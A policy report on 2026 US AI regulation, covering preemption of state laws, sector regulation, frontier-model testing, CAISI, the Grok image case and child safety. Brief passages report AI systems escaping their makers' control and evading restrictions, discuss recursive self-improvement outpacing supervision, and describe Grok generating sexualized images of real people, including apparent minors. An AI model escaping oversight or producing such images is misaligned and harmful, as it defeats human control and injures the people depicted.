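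Utah set up its version in its AI Policy Act of 2024, which also created a state office for AI policy. The office can sign an agreement that reduces a company's possible fines or gives it time to fix a violation before the state imposes a penalty. For example, a start-up might want to offer a chatbot that helps teenagers with anxiety but not know whether the state would consider this unlicensed therapy. It could ask the office for an agreement, accept limits on whom the chatbot may serve, and find out before investing in a full launch. The same act that lets the state relax its rules for AI also adds some, requiring certain professionals to tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

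Kratsios is enthusiastic about both state sandboxes and preemption, which are slightly at odds. A state can waive only its own rules, so the more state AI rules Congress removes, the less a state sandbox has to offer. It could still relax older state laws that happen to cover an AI product, like the licensing rules for therapists. But Utah can't excuse a company from federal requirements, such as those for medical devices.

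A federal agency would have to run the sandbox for those. Nabil pointed out that the AI Action Plan recommended sandboxes but gave little detail on how they would work, and that without a statute they could vary between agencies and disappear with the next administration. He asked Congress to authorize sandboxes within single sectors and across several agencies. He wrote that any relief should be narrow and have an expiry date, and that agencies should document how the results affect later rules.

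### What the March recommendations proposed

The administration did ask Congress for federal sandboxes in March, when the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) recommended "regulatory sandboxes for AI applications" to support American leadership in developing and deploying AI. The recommendation is one sentence long and contains none of Nabil's details. It doesn't specify which rules agencies could relax, for how long, or who would supervise the companies. It also doesn't mention the state sandboxes that Kratsios had wanted the framework to encourage.

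The next recommendation is for Congress to fund work that makes federal datasets available to companies and universities in "AI-ready formats" for training models. A great deal of government data is hard to use for this purpose because agencies store it in incompatible forms or describe it poorly. In January, Kratsios had asked the subcommittee for related policies that would let science agencies share data for the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in research. The March version extends the idea to private industry. It could help start-ups, which are less able than large companies to buy or collect their own data, though the document does not specify which datasets Congress should include or on what terms.

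The administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," with some exceptions, and to ensure a "minimally burdensome national standard" rather than "fifty discordant ones." Both quoted descriptions of the standards come almost directly from the December order in the Federal Register. The recommendations include no way to measure a burden, either in money or by the size of the company that bears it.

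The March document omits the argument about start-ups, which Trump had made in the December order and Kratsios had built his January case on. It says instead that a patchwork would hurt "national competitiveness." When Kratsios and Sacks presented it to Fox News, they spoke of one national policy and America's lead in the AI race, and didn't mention small companies in their published remarks. The recommendations include grants, tax incentives and technical assistance to help small businesses adopt AI tools, but no exemptions for small developers.

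## Regulating AI by sector instead of by one general law

Kratsios wanted one national policy to replace the states' AI laws, but he wanted AI regulated by sector rather than by one general law. On January 14 he told Representative Rouzer that the country needed a "use case sector-specific approach." He said the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should keep regulating AI-powered medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should keep regulating drones. In Lima-Strong's transcript, he cited the European Union's AI Act as the mistake to avoid, a "one-size-fits-all" regime that leads to less innovation.

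The two positions are compatible. A start-up that sells diagnostic software would deal with the same federal regulator in every state, and a drone maker would deal with a different federal regulator.

### What the approach covers

Under sector-specific regulation, the agency responsible for a field also regulates AI in that field, usually with powers it already has. Other kinds of AI rules apply for different reasons:

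| Approach | What brings a product under the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector-specific regulation | Its use in a field that a federal agency oversees | The FDA reviews software that reads medical scans |
| General AI statute | Being an AI system, with duties that depend on the risk of the use | The EU AI Act |
| Frontier-model rules | The capability or training scale of the model, whatever its use | California's SB 53 |
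| State sector rules | Its use in a field that a state oversees | Texas health practitioners must check AI output before adding it to a patient's record |

The advantage of the sector approach is expertise. FDA reviewers have judged diagnostic tests for decades and know to ask how often a new one misses a tumor. The approach works less well for products that belong to several fields or to none. Kratsios told Rouzer that a drone on a farm concerns the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture, and that his office brings such agencies together. He did not discuss products that no agency oversees.

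MeriTalk took Kratsios's answer as a hint that the framework would "leave room for sector-specific regulation." That may be right, but both of his examples were federal agencies. States also regulate those fields: they license doctors, and many restrict drone surveillance. Nothing he told Rouzer indicates whether Texas could keep its rule on patient records, and the December order's three carve-outs do not mention medicine.

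### The European comparison

The EU AI Act is a general statute, but its rules depend on how the AI is used. It bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter ones on "limited-risk" systems, categories that the law firm Kennedys lists in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Hiring software is high-risk, so its maker must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The maker of a customer service chatbot mainly has to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine, and the maker of a spam filter has almost no duties.

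The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* that even in a high-risk field, a company can judge that its own system is not high-risk, based on the system's purpose. Software that only converts job applications into a standard format might qualify. The company must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots, to document how their models work and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents.

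The EU leaves most requirements for AI in drones to its aviation rules, so Kratsios's drone example shows less difference between the two systems than he implied. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a marked-up text of the EU's AI Act, lists the EU's main aviation safety regulation among the laws that the Act amends.

His criticism fits diagnostics better. Under the Act as the EU passed it in 2024, most makers of AI diagnostic devices would have to meet the high-risk duties in addition to medical device law. The EU has conceded that such overlaps are a problem. When it announced a political deal in May 2026, in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, it promised to avoid duplication between the Act and product safety laws, especially the machinery law.

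The EU also delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring until December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the amendments, which the EU published in July 2026, are meant to make the Act easier to apply without changing its basic aims, as NetLaw noted. They also strengthened central supervision of systems built on general-purpose models, which is not a move toward regulation by sector.

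Kratsios gave the subcommittee no evidence that the Act had reduced innovation. Its duties for high-risk AI systems did not yet apply when he spoke, so any effect would have come from companies preparing for them or from the smaller parts of the Act already in force.

### From diagnostic devices to frontier models

Existing law handles Kratsios's own example well. Suppose a company wants to sell software that flags possible lung cancer on scans. Because the software is intended for diagnosis, it is a medical device, and the company usually has to convince the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. At the same time, the company can ask the agency to approve a plan for later changes, so that it can retrain the software within set limits without a new application. After the sale, the FDA can act on reports of malfunctions, and state medical boards and courts deal with a doctor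 who relies on the software carelessly.

Someone with chest pain might ask a general chatbot whether to go to a hospital. The FDA's authority over the chatbot depends on its intended use, which the agency infers mainly from the company's claims and the product's design. A company that sells its chatbot as an assistant for everything can argue that it isn't a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. If the company launched a health version of the same model and promised that it could diagnose heart disease, the FDA would have a much stronger case for regulating it. The Federal Trade Commission could act against false advertising in either case, but it doesn't check medical answers before a product's release. So the FDA, which has the medical expertise, might have no authority over the product that more patients use.

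The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the obvious federal agency to oversee AI hiring tools. Federal law forbids an employer to discriminate, whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. But the EEOC doesn't approve hiring software before employers use it. It normally steps in only after someone complains, and applicants rarely know how a program ranked the other candidates.

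Hiring software can also disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, for example by favoring applicants with no gaps in their work history, which may count against mothers. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The sector approach provides a law against it and an agency, the EEOC, to enforce that law. But in April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, so the EEOC is unlikely to pursue one, though rejected applicants can still sue. Colorado was trying to deal with discrimination by hiring software through its own law, which Beyer mentioned at the hearing.

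Kratsios's approach is least suited to a frontier model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The danger exists before anyone uses the model in a particular sector, and an attacker could turn the model against a hospital, a bank and a power company in the same week. Each victim has its own regulator, but none of those regulators oversees the model's developer.

The administration faced this case in June 2026. On June 2, Trump signed an order directing security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models," after consulting several officials, including the holder of Kratsios's White House post. Developers can then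 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company could export its Mythos and Fable models or give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and access to them. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic said the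 directive did not specify the security concern, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the directive. By the end of the month, Commerce had authorized release to specific trusted partners.

So a federal department acted on a frontier model, but it used its power over exports because no agency had a power designed for the purpose. An export rule is an awkward substitute because it depends on who receives the technology, and cyberattacks can also come from Americans.

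The voluntary process also has gaps. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find every risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by September 10. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centers, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money.

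### The exchange on self-improving AI

In January, George Whitesides asked Kratsios about a more speculative danger, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build an even better one, perhaps faster than people can supervise. Whitesides said he was generally enthusiastic about AI, but thought it "probably irresponsible not to have a plan."

Kratsios answered that the government should fund researchers working on the problem. He opposed "attempting to regulate hypothetical harms that have not been proven," which he said could damage the AI economy and do more harm than good.

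A good argument for Kratsios's position is that a regulator has to know what to forbid, and in January 2026 a sensible limit on AI's role in AI research would have been hard to write. Programmers at AI companies were already using AI to write code, so a broad limit would have covered ordinary programming, and a narrower one might have missed the dangerous uses. Researchers could work out what to measure before Congress wrote a rule. A premature rule would slow American companies without binding Chinese ones.

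If lawmakers wait for proof, some harms may not leave time to respond. Car safety regulators can learn from crashes because there are many of them and each does limited harm. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, the first convincing proof could come when their developers were already losing control. Beyer made a similar point later in the hearing, warning that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow." Lawmakers also have less burdensome options than a ban, such as requiring developers to report how much of their research AI performs. This would be a small burden if the fear turned out to be mistaken.

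Events in 2026 strengthened Whitesides's position. In November, Hammond, of the technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that frontier models could make "Fields Medal-worthy" discoveries in mathematics in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. Hammond also argued that the prospect of AI automating its own research had moved from speculation to "an urgent question of national readiness." Discoveries in mathematics don't prove that AI can improve itself without human help, but they make the possibility harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

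After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. An agent that evades its restrictions is a different problem from one that designs its successor, but to supervise either, a government must be able to see what is happening inside AI companies.

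Much of the disagreement is about what counts as proof. Kratsios's rule means waiting for an accident unless test results also count. If they do, the government could act on a model that shows a dangerous ability in a laboratory, which is roughly the idea behind the June order's cyber benchmark. This approach requires someone to design reliable tests.

### Measurement at NIST and CAISI

Kratsios wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to do that work. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards but cannot fine a company or ban a product. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

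Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked how government should reduce AI risks. Kratsios replied that NIST and CAISI should develop "advanced metrology on model evaluation" (metrology is the science of measurement). NIST might, for instance, work out how to measure the error rate of an AI system that reads X-rays, including whether the rate changes when a hospital uses a different scanner. The FDA would then decide how many errors are acceptable. Obernolte described such evaluations as a toolbox for sector regulators, who would otherwise each have to invent their own.

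Kratsios thought people paid too much attention to a "small handful of frontier models." He told Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, that most businesses would use models fine-tuned for a specific job, meaning trained further on specialized data. Focusing on specialized models makes sense for a hospital, because a general test shows little about how well a model will work for its patients. But the ability to find weaknesses in software can come from the underlying model, and testing each specialized version would be a slow way to discover it. The June order returned the focus of government testing to frontier models.

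McBride had asked about her bill with Obernolte, the READ AI Models Act, which would create standard evaluation documents for AI models, similar to nutrition labels. Kratsios said such ideas were things to "look at and think about." He was more enthusiastic when Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, urged NIST to bring companies together on standards for how AI agents communicate. Foster counted at least six competing standards. Kratsios said his team had just been discussing the subject and offered to follow up.

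He also wanted to "depoliticize" NIST. IAPP linked this to the AI Action Plan's goal of removing references to bias and discrimination from the institute's guidance on AI risk. That could make NIST less useful for hiring tools, because checking whether a tool discriminates requires comparing its results for different groups.

Democrats doubted that NIST had enough staff for this work. Subramanyam said the agency had fired more than 400 employees, and Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with those cuts. The administration had proposed reducing NIST's budget, but congressional appropriators voted in early January to increase it.

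Obernolte asked whether Congress should establish CAISI in law, which he planned to propose in a bill. He argued that evaluation is a long-term task and that each new administration should not have to create a new body for it. Kratsios praised the center's work on standards but did not say whether Congress should establish it in law.

Later events support Obernolte's argument. In April the center's new director lost the job within days of being hired, and a successor resigned after a few months, ABC News reported. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the center to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By November the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent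 leader. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the center more influence and money, while others feared political interference.

A statute could not have guaranteed good leadership, but it could have required the center to publish. Publication matters a great deal for Kratsios's plan because a hospital or bank can't use a test it doesn't have access to.

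### What the March recommendations asked for

In March the White House confirmed the preference Kratsios had expressed to Rouzer. It asked Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and "industry-led standards."

In January, Kratsios spoke of a sector-specific approach to regulation. The White House worded this slightly differently in its March text, asking Congress to support the "development and deployment of sector-specific AI applications" through existing regulators. An agency could follow that recommendation by approving products faster, without writing any new safeguards. The White House did not ask Congress to give the FDA, the EEOC or any other regulator more staff or authority over AI, and it did not propose a way to decide which agency is responsible for a general chatbot.

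"Industry-led standards" are usually technical specifications that companies agree on through a standards organization. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Engineers who build AI systems may know best what is practical, but their employers have an incentive to favor requirements their products already meet. NIST could provide independent measurements for this process, as Kratsios wanted in January, but the March recommendations mention neither NIST nor CAISI.

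A separate recommendation, in the part on protecting communities, is for Congress to ensure that national security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what frontier models can do and any security concerns they raise. The agencies should also plan how to reduce those concerns, partly by consulting the developers. They would not gain power to delay or stop a release. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, observed that frontier risks were not a major focus of the document but thought this recommendation could win support from both parties.

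The White House also wanted to bar states from regulating AI development. CSET inferred that the administration would prefer Congress to do this without adding federal regulation. That would matter little for a diagnostic device, which the FDA would still review. But Congress would remove state safety rules for frontier models, such as California's, while giving federal agencies only the capacity to study and plan for the risks.

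## Protecting children

Kratsios told his CES audience that the framework should protect children as well as promote innovation. A federal AI law could protect children in two ways. Congress could put new duties on AI companies, such as requiring chatbots to respond safely when a teenager mentions suicide. It could also exempt state child-safety laws from preemption so that children keep the protections they already have, but that alone would not help children in states without such laws.

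In the December order, Trump told the drafters to spare state child-safety laws, but he didn't specify a federal duty, a penalty or an agency to enforce it. He wrote only that the framework "should also ensure that children are protected," according to the text in the Federal Register. Kratsios did not provide those details in either of his January appearances.

### The Grok exchange

The subcommittee could ask Kratsios about a recent case involving Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users were asking Grok to undress people in photos, and its public account on the social network X posted the results. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They estimate that at least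 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

The number of images showing children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images. From this it estimated a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. Chance alone could make that figure wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the images may have been legal. But even a tenth of the estimate would be more than 2,000 images.

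The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges government purchases, made a deal with xAI in September 2025 to offer Grok to federal agencies at a discount, MeriTalk reported. Representative Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, told the hearing that the Pentagon had just announced plans to put Grok on its classified and unclassified networks.

Zoe Lofgren asked Kratsios whether he had been involved in the GSA deal and whether it was still active. She also asked whether he had tried to stop agencies from using Grok until xAI fixed the problem, and whether he had briefed Trump or contacted the Justice Department. In Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios replied that he was not involved in GSA's procurement decisions or personally involved with Grok "in any way." He said misuse of AI calls for "accountability for harmful or inappropriate use, not necessarily blanket restrictions" on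 the technology, and that federal employees who misused a government AI system should lose their positions. He did not say whether the deal was still active or whether he had briefed the president.

Lofgren mainly objected that xAI was taking federal money while its product made these images for the public. Punishing federal employees would not change that. When Friedman later asked Kratsios to commit to ending partnerships with AI companies that break the law, Kratsios again talked about employees.

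His general principle is reasonable, because banning image editors would also take away their many harmless uses. But a government can do something between banning a tool and punishing its users afterward. Lofgren wanted xAI to create "a barrier to this misuse," and X soon showed that a narrow restriction was possible without shutting down image generation. X had already limited image generation on its platform to paying users on January 8, which Lofgren said merely turned the abuse into revenue. House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026) noted a further change of policy after the hearing. X said that Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards, and that users of its separate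 app and website could still make sexual images in private.

Kratsios also referred Lofgren to an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office on how agencies should use AI. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen argued that this memo meant agencies had to stop using Grok, because it requires them to discontinue AI systems if they cannot adequately reduce foreseeable risks of severe harm. An agency might answer that its staff's use of Grok for office work carried no such risk. Kratsios did not discuss how the memo applied to Grok.

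### The Take It Down Act

Kratsios cited the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Trump had signed in May 2025, to show that the administration would accept guardrails. The act made it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images online and required platforms to remove them.

The crime covers real images and "digital forgeries," computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person did not consent to publication and that the publisher intended or caused harm. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Images that qualify as child pornography fall under separate federal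 laws.

The removal duty begins when the person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and says it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' own content. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

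When Kratsios cited the Act, platforms did not yet have to remove anything under it, because Congress had given them a year to prepare. Neither X nor xAI had a formal removal system for victims at the time, according to Gizmodo's *Here's When Elon Musk Will Finally Have to Reckon*. Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, four months after the hearing. The week before, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026).

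The Act fits the Grok case imperfectly. It borrows its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that covers exposed private parts and sexual acts, so a fake picture of someone in a bikini probably doesn't qualify. It is also unclear who published the images. A legal scholar wrote in The News Minute's *Grok produces sexualized photos of women and minors for users on X* that the criminal provisions apply to individuals who post such content, not to platforms. But on X a user asked for the image and Grok's account posted it. The user could deny publishing anything, and xAI could deny publishing it knowingly. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the Act defines neither "knowingly" nor "publish."

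The research service found a similar gap in the removal duty. The Act's criminal provisions cover "digital forgeries," but its removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions." A court could conclude that platforms don't have to remove fakes, or it could decide that they do because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. Congress also didn't say how the duty relates to Section 230, the law that shields online services from much liability for what their users post.

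Even where the Act clearly applies, a victim has to find the image before requesting its removal, and many people can see or copy it within 48 hours. The Act doesn't require an AI company to stop its model from making such images.

Three of the lawmakers who wrote the Act, two Democrats and a Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate the Grok images, according to *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation*, from Madeleine Dean's office. But Lofgren told the news site NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the Science Committee to sign her letter to Musk and that none did.

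Minnesota tried to restrict the tools themselves with a law against "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, a page of posts on the technology site Techdirt, condemned such apps but called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and pretty clearly unconstitutional. This gives some support to Kratsios's concern about blanket restrictions. He favored accountability instead, and individual users have faced it. Another Techdirt page, *csam* (2026), by Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, describes arrests of people accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, some based on X's own reports. Victims have also sued xAI, and xAI has sued a user. The company's own accountability was still in dispute in July 2026.

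### The question about developers' duties

When George Whitesides asked what companies owe children, Kratsios talked mainly about education. He pointed to the White House AI Education Task Force, which he chairs, and said AI literacy would help children understand how to use the technology.

AI literacy can teach a child that a chatbot makes things up or isn't really a friend, but it puts the work on schools, parents and the child. Whitesides had asked what companies should do, though he did not press the point.

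### What the White House asked for in March

In March, the White House published the federal duties that Kratsios had not named in January. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins with children and says that AI services and platforms "must take measures" to protect them. The White House also asks Congress to build on the Take It Down Act and makes several more specific recommendations.

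One proposal is for Congress to give parents "robust tools" to manage their children's privacy settings, screen time, account controls and exposure to content. Presumably AI companies would have to build these tools, though the White House didn't specify who would provide them. In an interview with The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, Kratsios said these controls were potentially even more important than checking users' ages.

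The White House also recommends that Congress set "commercially reasonable, privacy protective" age-assurance requirements for AI services that minors are likely to use. It did not define "minors," and child-safety advocates told The Daily Signal that they wanted Congress to cover everyone under 18.

The same services would have to include "features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm to minors." This recommendation comes closest to answering Whitesides. But the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) observed in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the White House did not specify the features. A company might display the number of a crisis line, or it might train its model to refuse sexual role-play with a child and alert a parent when the child seems suicidal. Both would reduce a risk, but their costs would be very different.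 The Grok case also shows a gap in the recommendation, which applies only to services that minors are likely to use. An undressing app for adults could escape it even if those adults upload photos of children.

Under the framework, Congress should "affirm" that existing child privacy protections apply to AI, including limits on collecting data for training models and for targeted advertising. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Juggles Kids Privacy And Innovation Push* (2026) described this as a request to clarify existing rules. The main federal one is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know a user is under 13, so affirming it would do little for a 15-year-old. It could still matter in combination with age checks, because a company that has checked a user's age can't claim not to know it.

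Saubestre (2026) argued in *Trump's AI Policy Framework Leaves Most Vulnerable Exposed* that these limits contradict the White House's proposal to open federal datasets for AI training, since federal data includes information about people's health and finances. The two could be compatible if agencies removed children's records first, but the White House did not ask them to.

The White House also warned Congress against "ambiguous standards about permissible content, or open-ended liability," because they could lead to excessive litigation. This caution is reasonable, since a company that can't tell what the law requires may block harmless conversations about sex or depression, or shut teenagers out altogether. But when no regulator acts, lawsuits are how families get compensation, and sometimes internal documents. Lofgren had opened her remarks in January by mentioning chatbots that encouraged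 users with mental health problems to kill themselves.

Kratsios told The Daily Signal that he wanted Congress to set "specific standards," but the duty to include safety features is vague. If Congress enacted it as written and also limited liability, a parent suing over a child's death would struggle to show what the company should have done differently. In January Kratsios had said that misuse requires accountability, but the March document focuses more on limiting companies' liability.

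The last child-safety recommendation is to let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws that protect children. "Generally applicable" may not cover state laws written specifically for AI.

### How age assurance works

Age assurance means any method of finding out how old a user is, or at least whether the user is above a certain age. The methods differ in how much they demand of the user and how easily a child can get around them:

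| Method | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user enters a date of birth | A child can lie |
| Parental attestation | A parent confirms the child's age | The service may not know whether the adult is really the parent |
| Age estimation | Software guesses the user's age from a selfie or from behavior | It makes mistakes near the age limit |
| Document check | The user shows an identity document | It requires sensitive data, and some people have no document |

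The White House gave parental attestation as its example. Kratsios told The Daily Signal that the most basic step would be age assurance in app stores, so that parents can make sure their children's apps are approved for minors. In such a system, a parent might enter a child's age when setting up a phone. The store would then ask for the parent's approval before the child downloads a chatbot, and tell the chatbot's maker that the user is a minor. One check could cover every app on the phone, but the child might still open the same chatbot in a web browser.

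Age-estimation software that is often wrong by two or three years can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. To keep minors out, a service could ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Most older adults would then pass with a selfie, but many people in their early twenties would have to show a document.

The privacy objection is that a service can't identify minors without checking adults too, and the records it collects are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled for age-related appeals. Chatbots add to the risk because people tell them about their health, relationships and beliefs, and an identity check could connect those conversations to a name. Supporters answer that a separate company can do the check, tell the service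 only that the user is over 18, and delete the document. Users would have to trust that company to do so. Parental attestation needs less data, which may be why the White House chose it as an example, but it is easier to fake.

The free speech objection is that age checks deter adults from reading and speaking anonymously and can keep minors from material they have a right to see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify age. States may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, and the Court accepted the burden on adults as incidental to that aim. Most of what a chatbot produces is not obscene for minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that children have free speech rights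 too. Congress would therefore find it easier to defend an age check for sexual role-play than one for every conversation with a general chatbot.

A rule that lets parents approve or read a child's chatbot conversations may protect a 12-year-old from manipulation, but it could also stop a 16-year-old from asking for help with an abusive parent.

### The burden on parents

Child-safety advocates worried that the White House was shifting responsibility from technology companies to parents, The Daily Signal reported. Clare Morell, a technology scholar at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, had told Congress that parental controls offer "extremely limited" protection. An internal Meta study found that parental supervision had little effect on children's use of social media, and TikTok acknowledged in an internal document that families don't use the controls. This evidence is about social media,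 but parents would face similar problems with chatbots. They have to know which ones their child uses, find the settings and keep up as the products change. The advocates also wanted limits on addictive design, such as the restrictions on infinite scrolling and auto-play in a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, but the March recommendations don't include any.

Saubestre, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, objected that the White House treated children only as "objects of protection." She argued that giving parents more control does not give children more privacy or more recourse when something goes wrong.

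Sacks defended the administration's emphasis on parents at a technology forum on March 24, calling parental empowerment the "North Star" and saying that parents should decide what is right for their children, according to Route Fifty's *GOP policy leads highlight child safety as key step* (2026). Whitford and Hughes (2026) reported in *White House AI czar says parental control 'north star'* that he applied this to social media as well as AI. He also said child safety was probably the most salient part of the framework. By June, the talks on preemption included online-safety bills.

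The White House can also point to the text, which would require companies to provide age assurance and safety features. The law firm Pinsent Masons described child safety as an exception to the administration's general opposition to burdensome rules.

The case for leaving decisions to parents is convincing for screen time, where families reasonably want different things. It is much weaker for sexual exploitation and self-harm, because hardly any parent would choose less protection against them. Companies most need a clear duty to address those risks, and the White House left Congress to define it.

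## Which state laws the framework would leave in force

Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's chairman, asked Kratsios on January 14 where federal regulation of AI should end and state regulation begin. In Obernolte's view, the federal government had to "go first." Congress would reserve for itself the parts of AI regulation it decided belong to interstate commerce, which Article I of the Constitution lets it regulate. The states could experiment with the rest.

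Kratsios answered that new legislation should not preempt "otherwise lawful" state action on three subjects. In Lima-Strong's transcript, these are child safety, "AI compute and data infrastructure," and state governments' own procurement and use of AI. ("Compute" means the chips and data centers that AI runs on.) A state could therefore keep laws that make chatbots block sexual content for children, limit how much water a data center draws, or require state agencies to test software before using it to decide who gets benefits. A law that makes AI companies explain their products to adults might be preempted, because it falls outside the three subjects.

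Kratsios took the three subjects from section 8(b) of the December order but left out two parts of that section. As printed in the Federal Register, the section protects state laws on AI infrastructure "other than generally applicable permitting reforms." This exception seems to let the drafters propose faster permits for construction in general, even if they override a state's rules for data centers. It mattered because Kratsios thought the states were now the main obstacle to building. Later in the hearing, he told Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, that the administration had done what it could on the federal side and that most bottlenecks "come down to state and local provisions."

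Kratsios also omitted the fourth item in section 8(b), "other topics as shall be determined." That item made the three subjects he listed a minimum. Trump did not specify who would determine the other topics, though presumably the two drafters would. Kratsios came close to acknowledging that the list was a minimum when he repeated it to Don Beyer and then said "there'll be more we can work on together."

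A state law on some other subject might also stay in force if it imposes a light enough burden, because Trump asked the drafters to preempt state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" framework. Beyer wanted to know who would judge what counts as burdensome.

### Who decides which laws are "onerous"

Beyer asked what part of the Constitution gave the director of OSTP the power to overrule laws passed by state legislatures. Kratsios did not name one. He said the secretary of commerce was responsible for the list of "onerous" laws, and he repeated that the matter "sits at Commerce" when discussing the criteria.

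Neither Kratsios nor the secretary can overrule a state law by putting it on a list, so Beyer's question exaggerated their power. A listed state still risked a lawsuit and the loss of broadband money, which Kratsios did not mention. Even a child-safety law could be listed, because section 8(b) limits only what the drafters may ask of Congress.

Beyer accepted preemption in principle, saying he didn't want a "Tower of Babel" in the states once Congress had passed a "meaningful framework." But he thought it wrong to hamstring the states before then. By his count, Congress had enacted one of about 80 bipartisan AI proposals.

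### The constitutional dispute

Zoe Lofgren had been blunter in her opening statement, calling the order unconstitutional. She objected that the administration, rather than Congress or the state legislatures, would decide which state laws were too burdensome and move billions of dollars accordingly. She acknowledged that California's governor, with the support of the state's congressional delegation, had vetoed a bill that went too far (probably SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of large AI models). But she thought Congress should not preempt the states while passing no law of its own, and she put into the record a letter in which 36 state attorneys general opposed what she called "slapdash" preemption.

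Her objection is hard to sustain against the order as a whole. A president can tell the attorney general to file lawsuits and the Commerce Department to write a report, but neither instruction changes state law. The Brennan Center judged the order weak for that reason.

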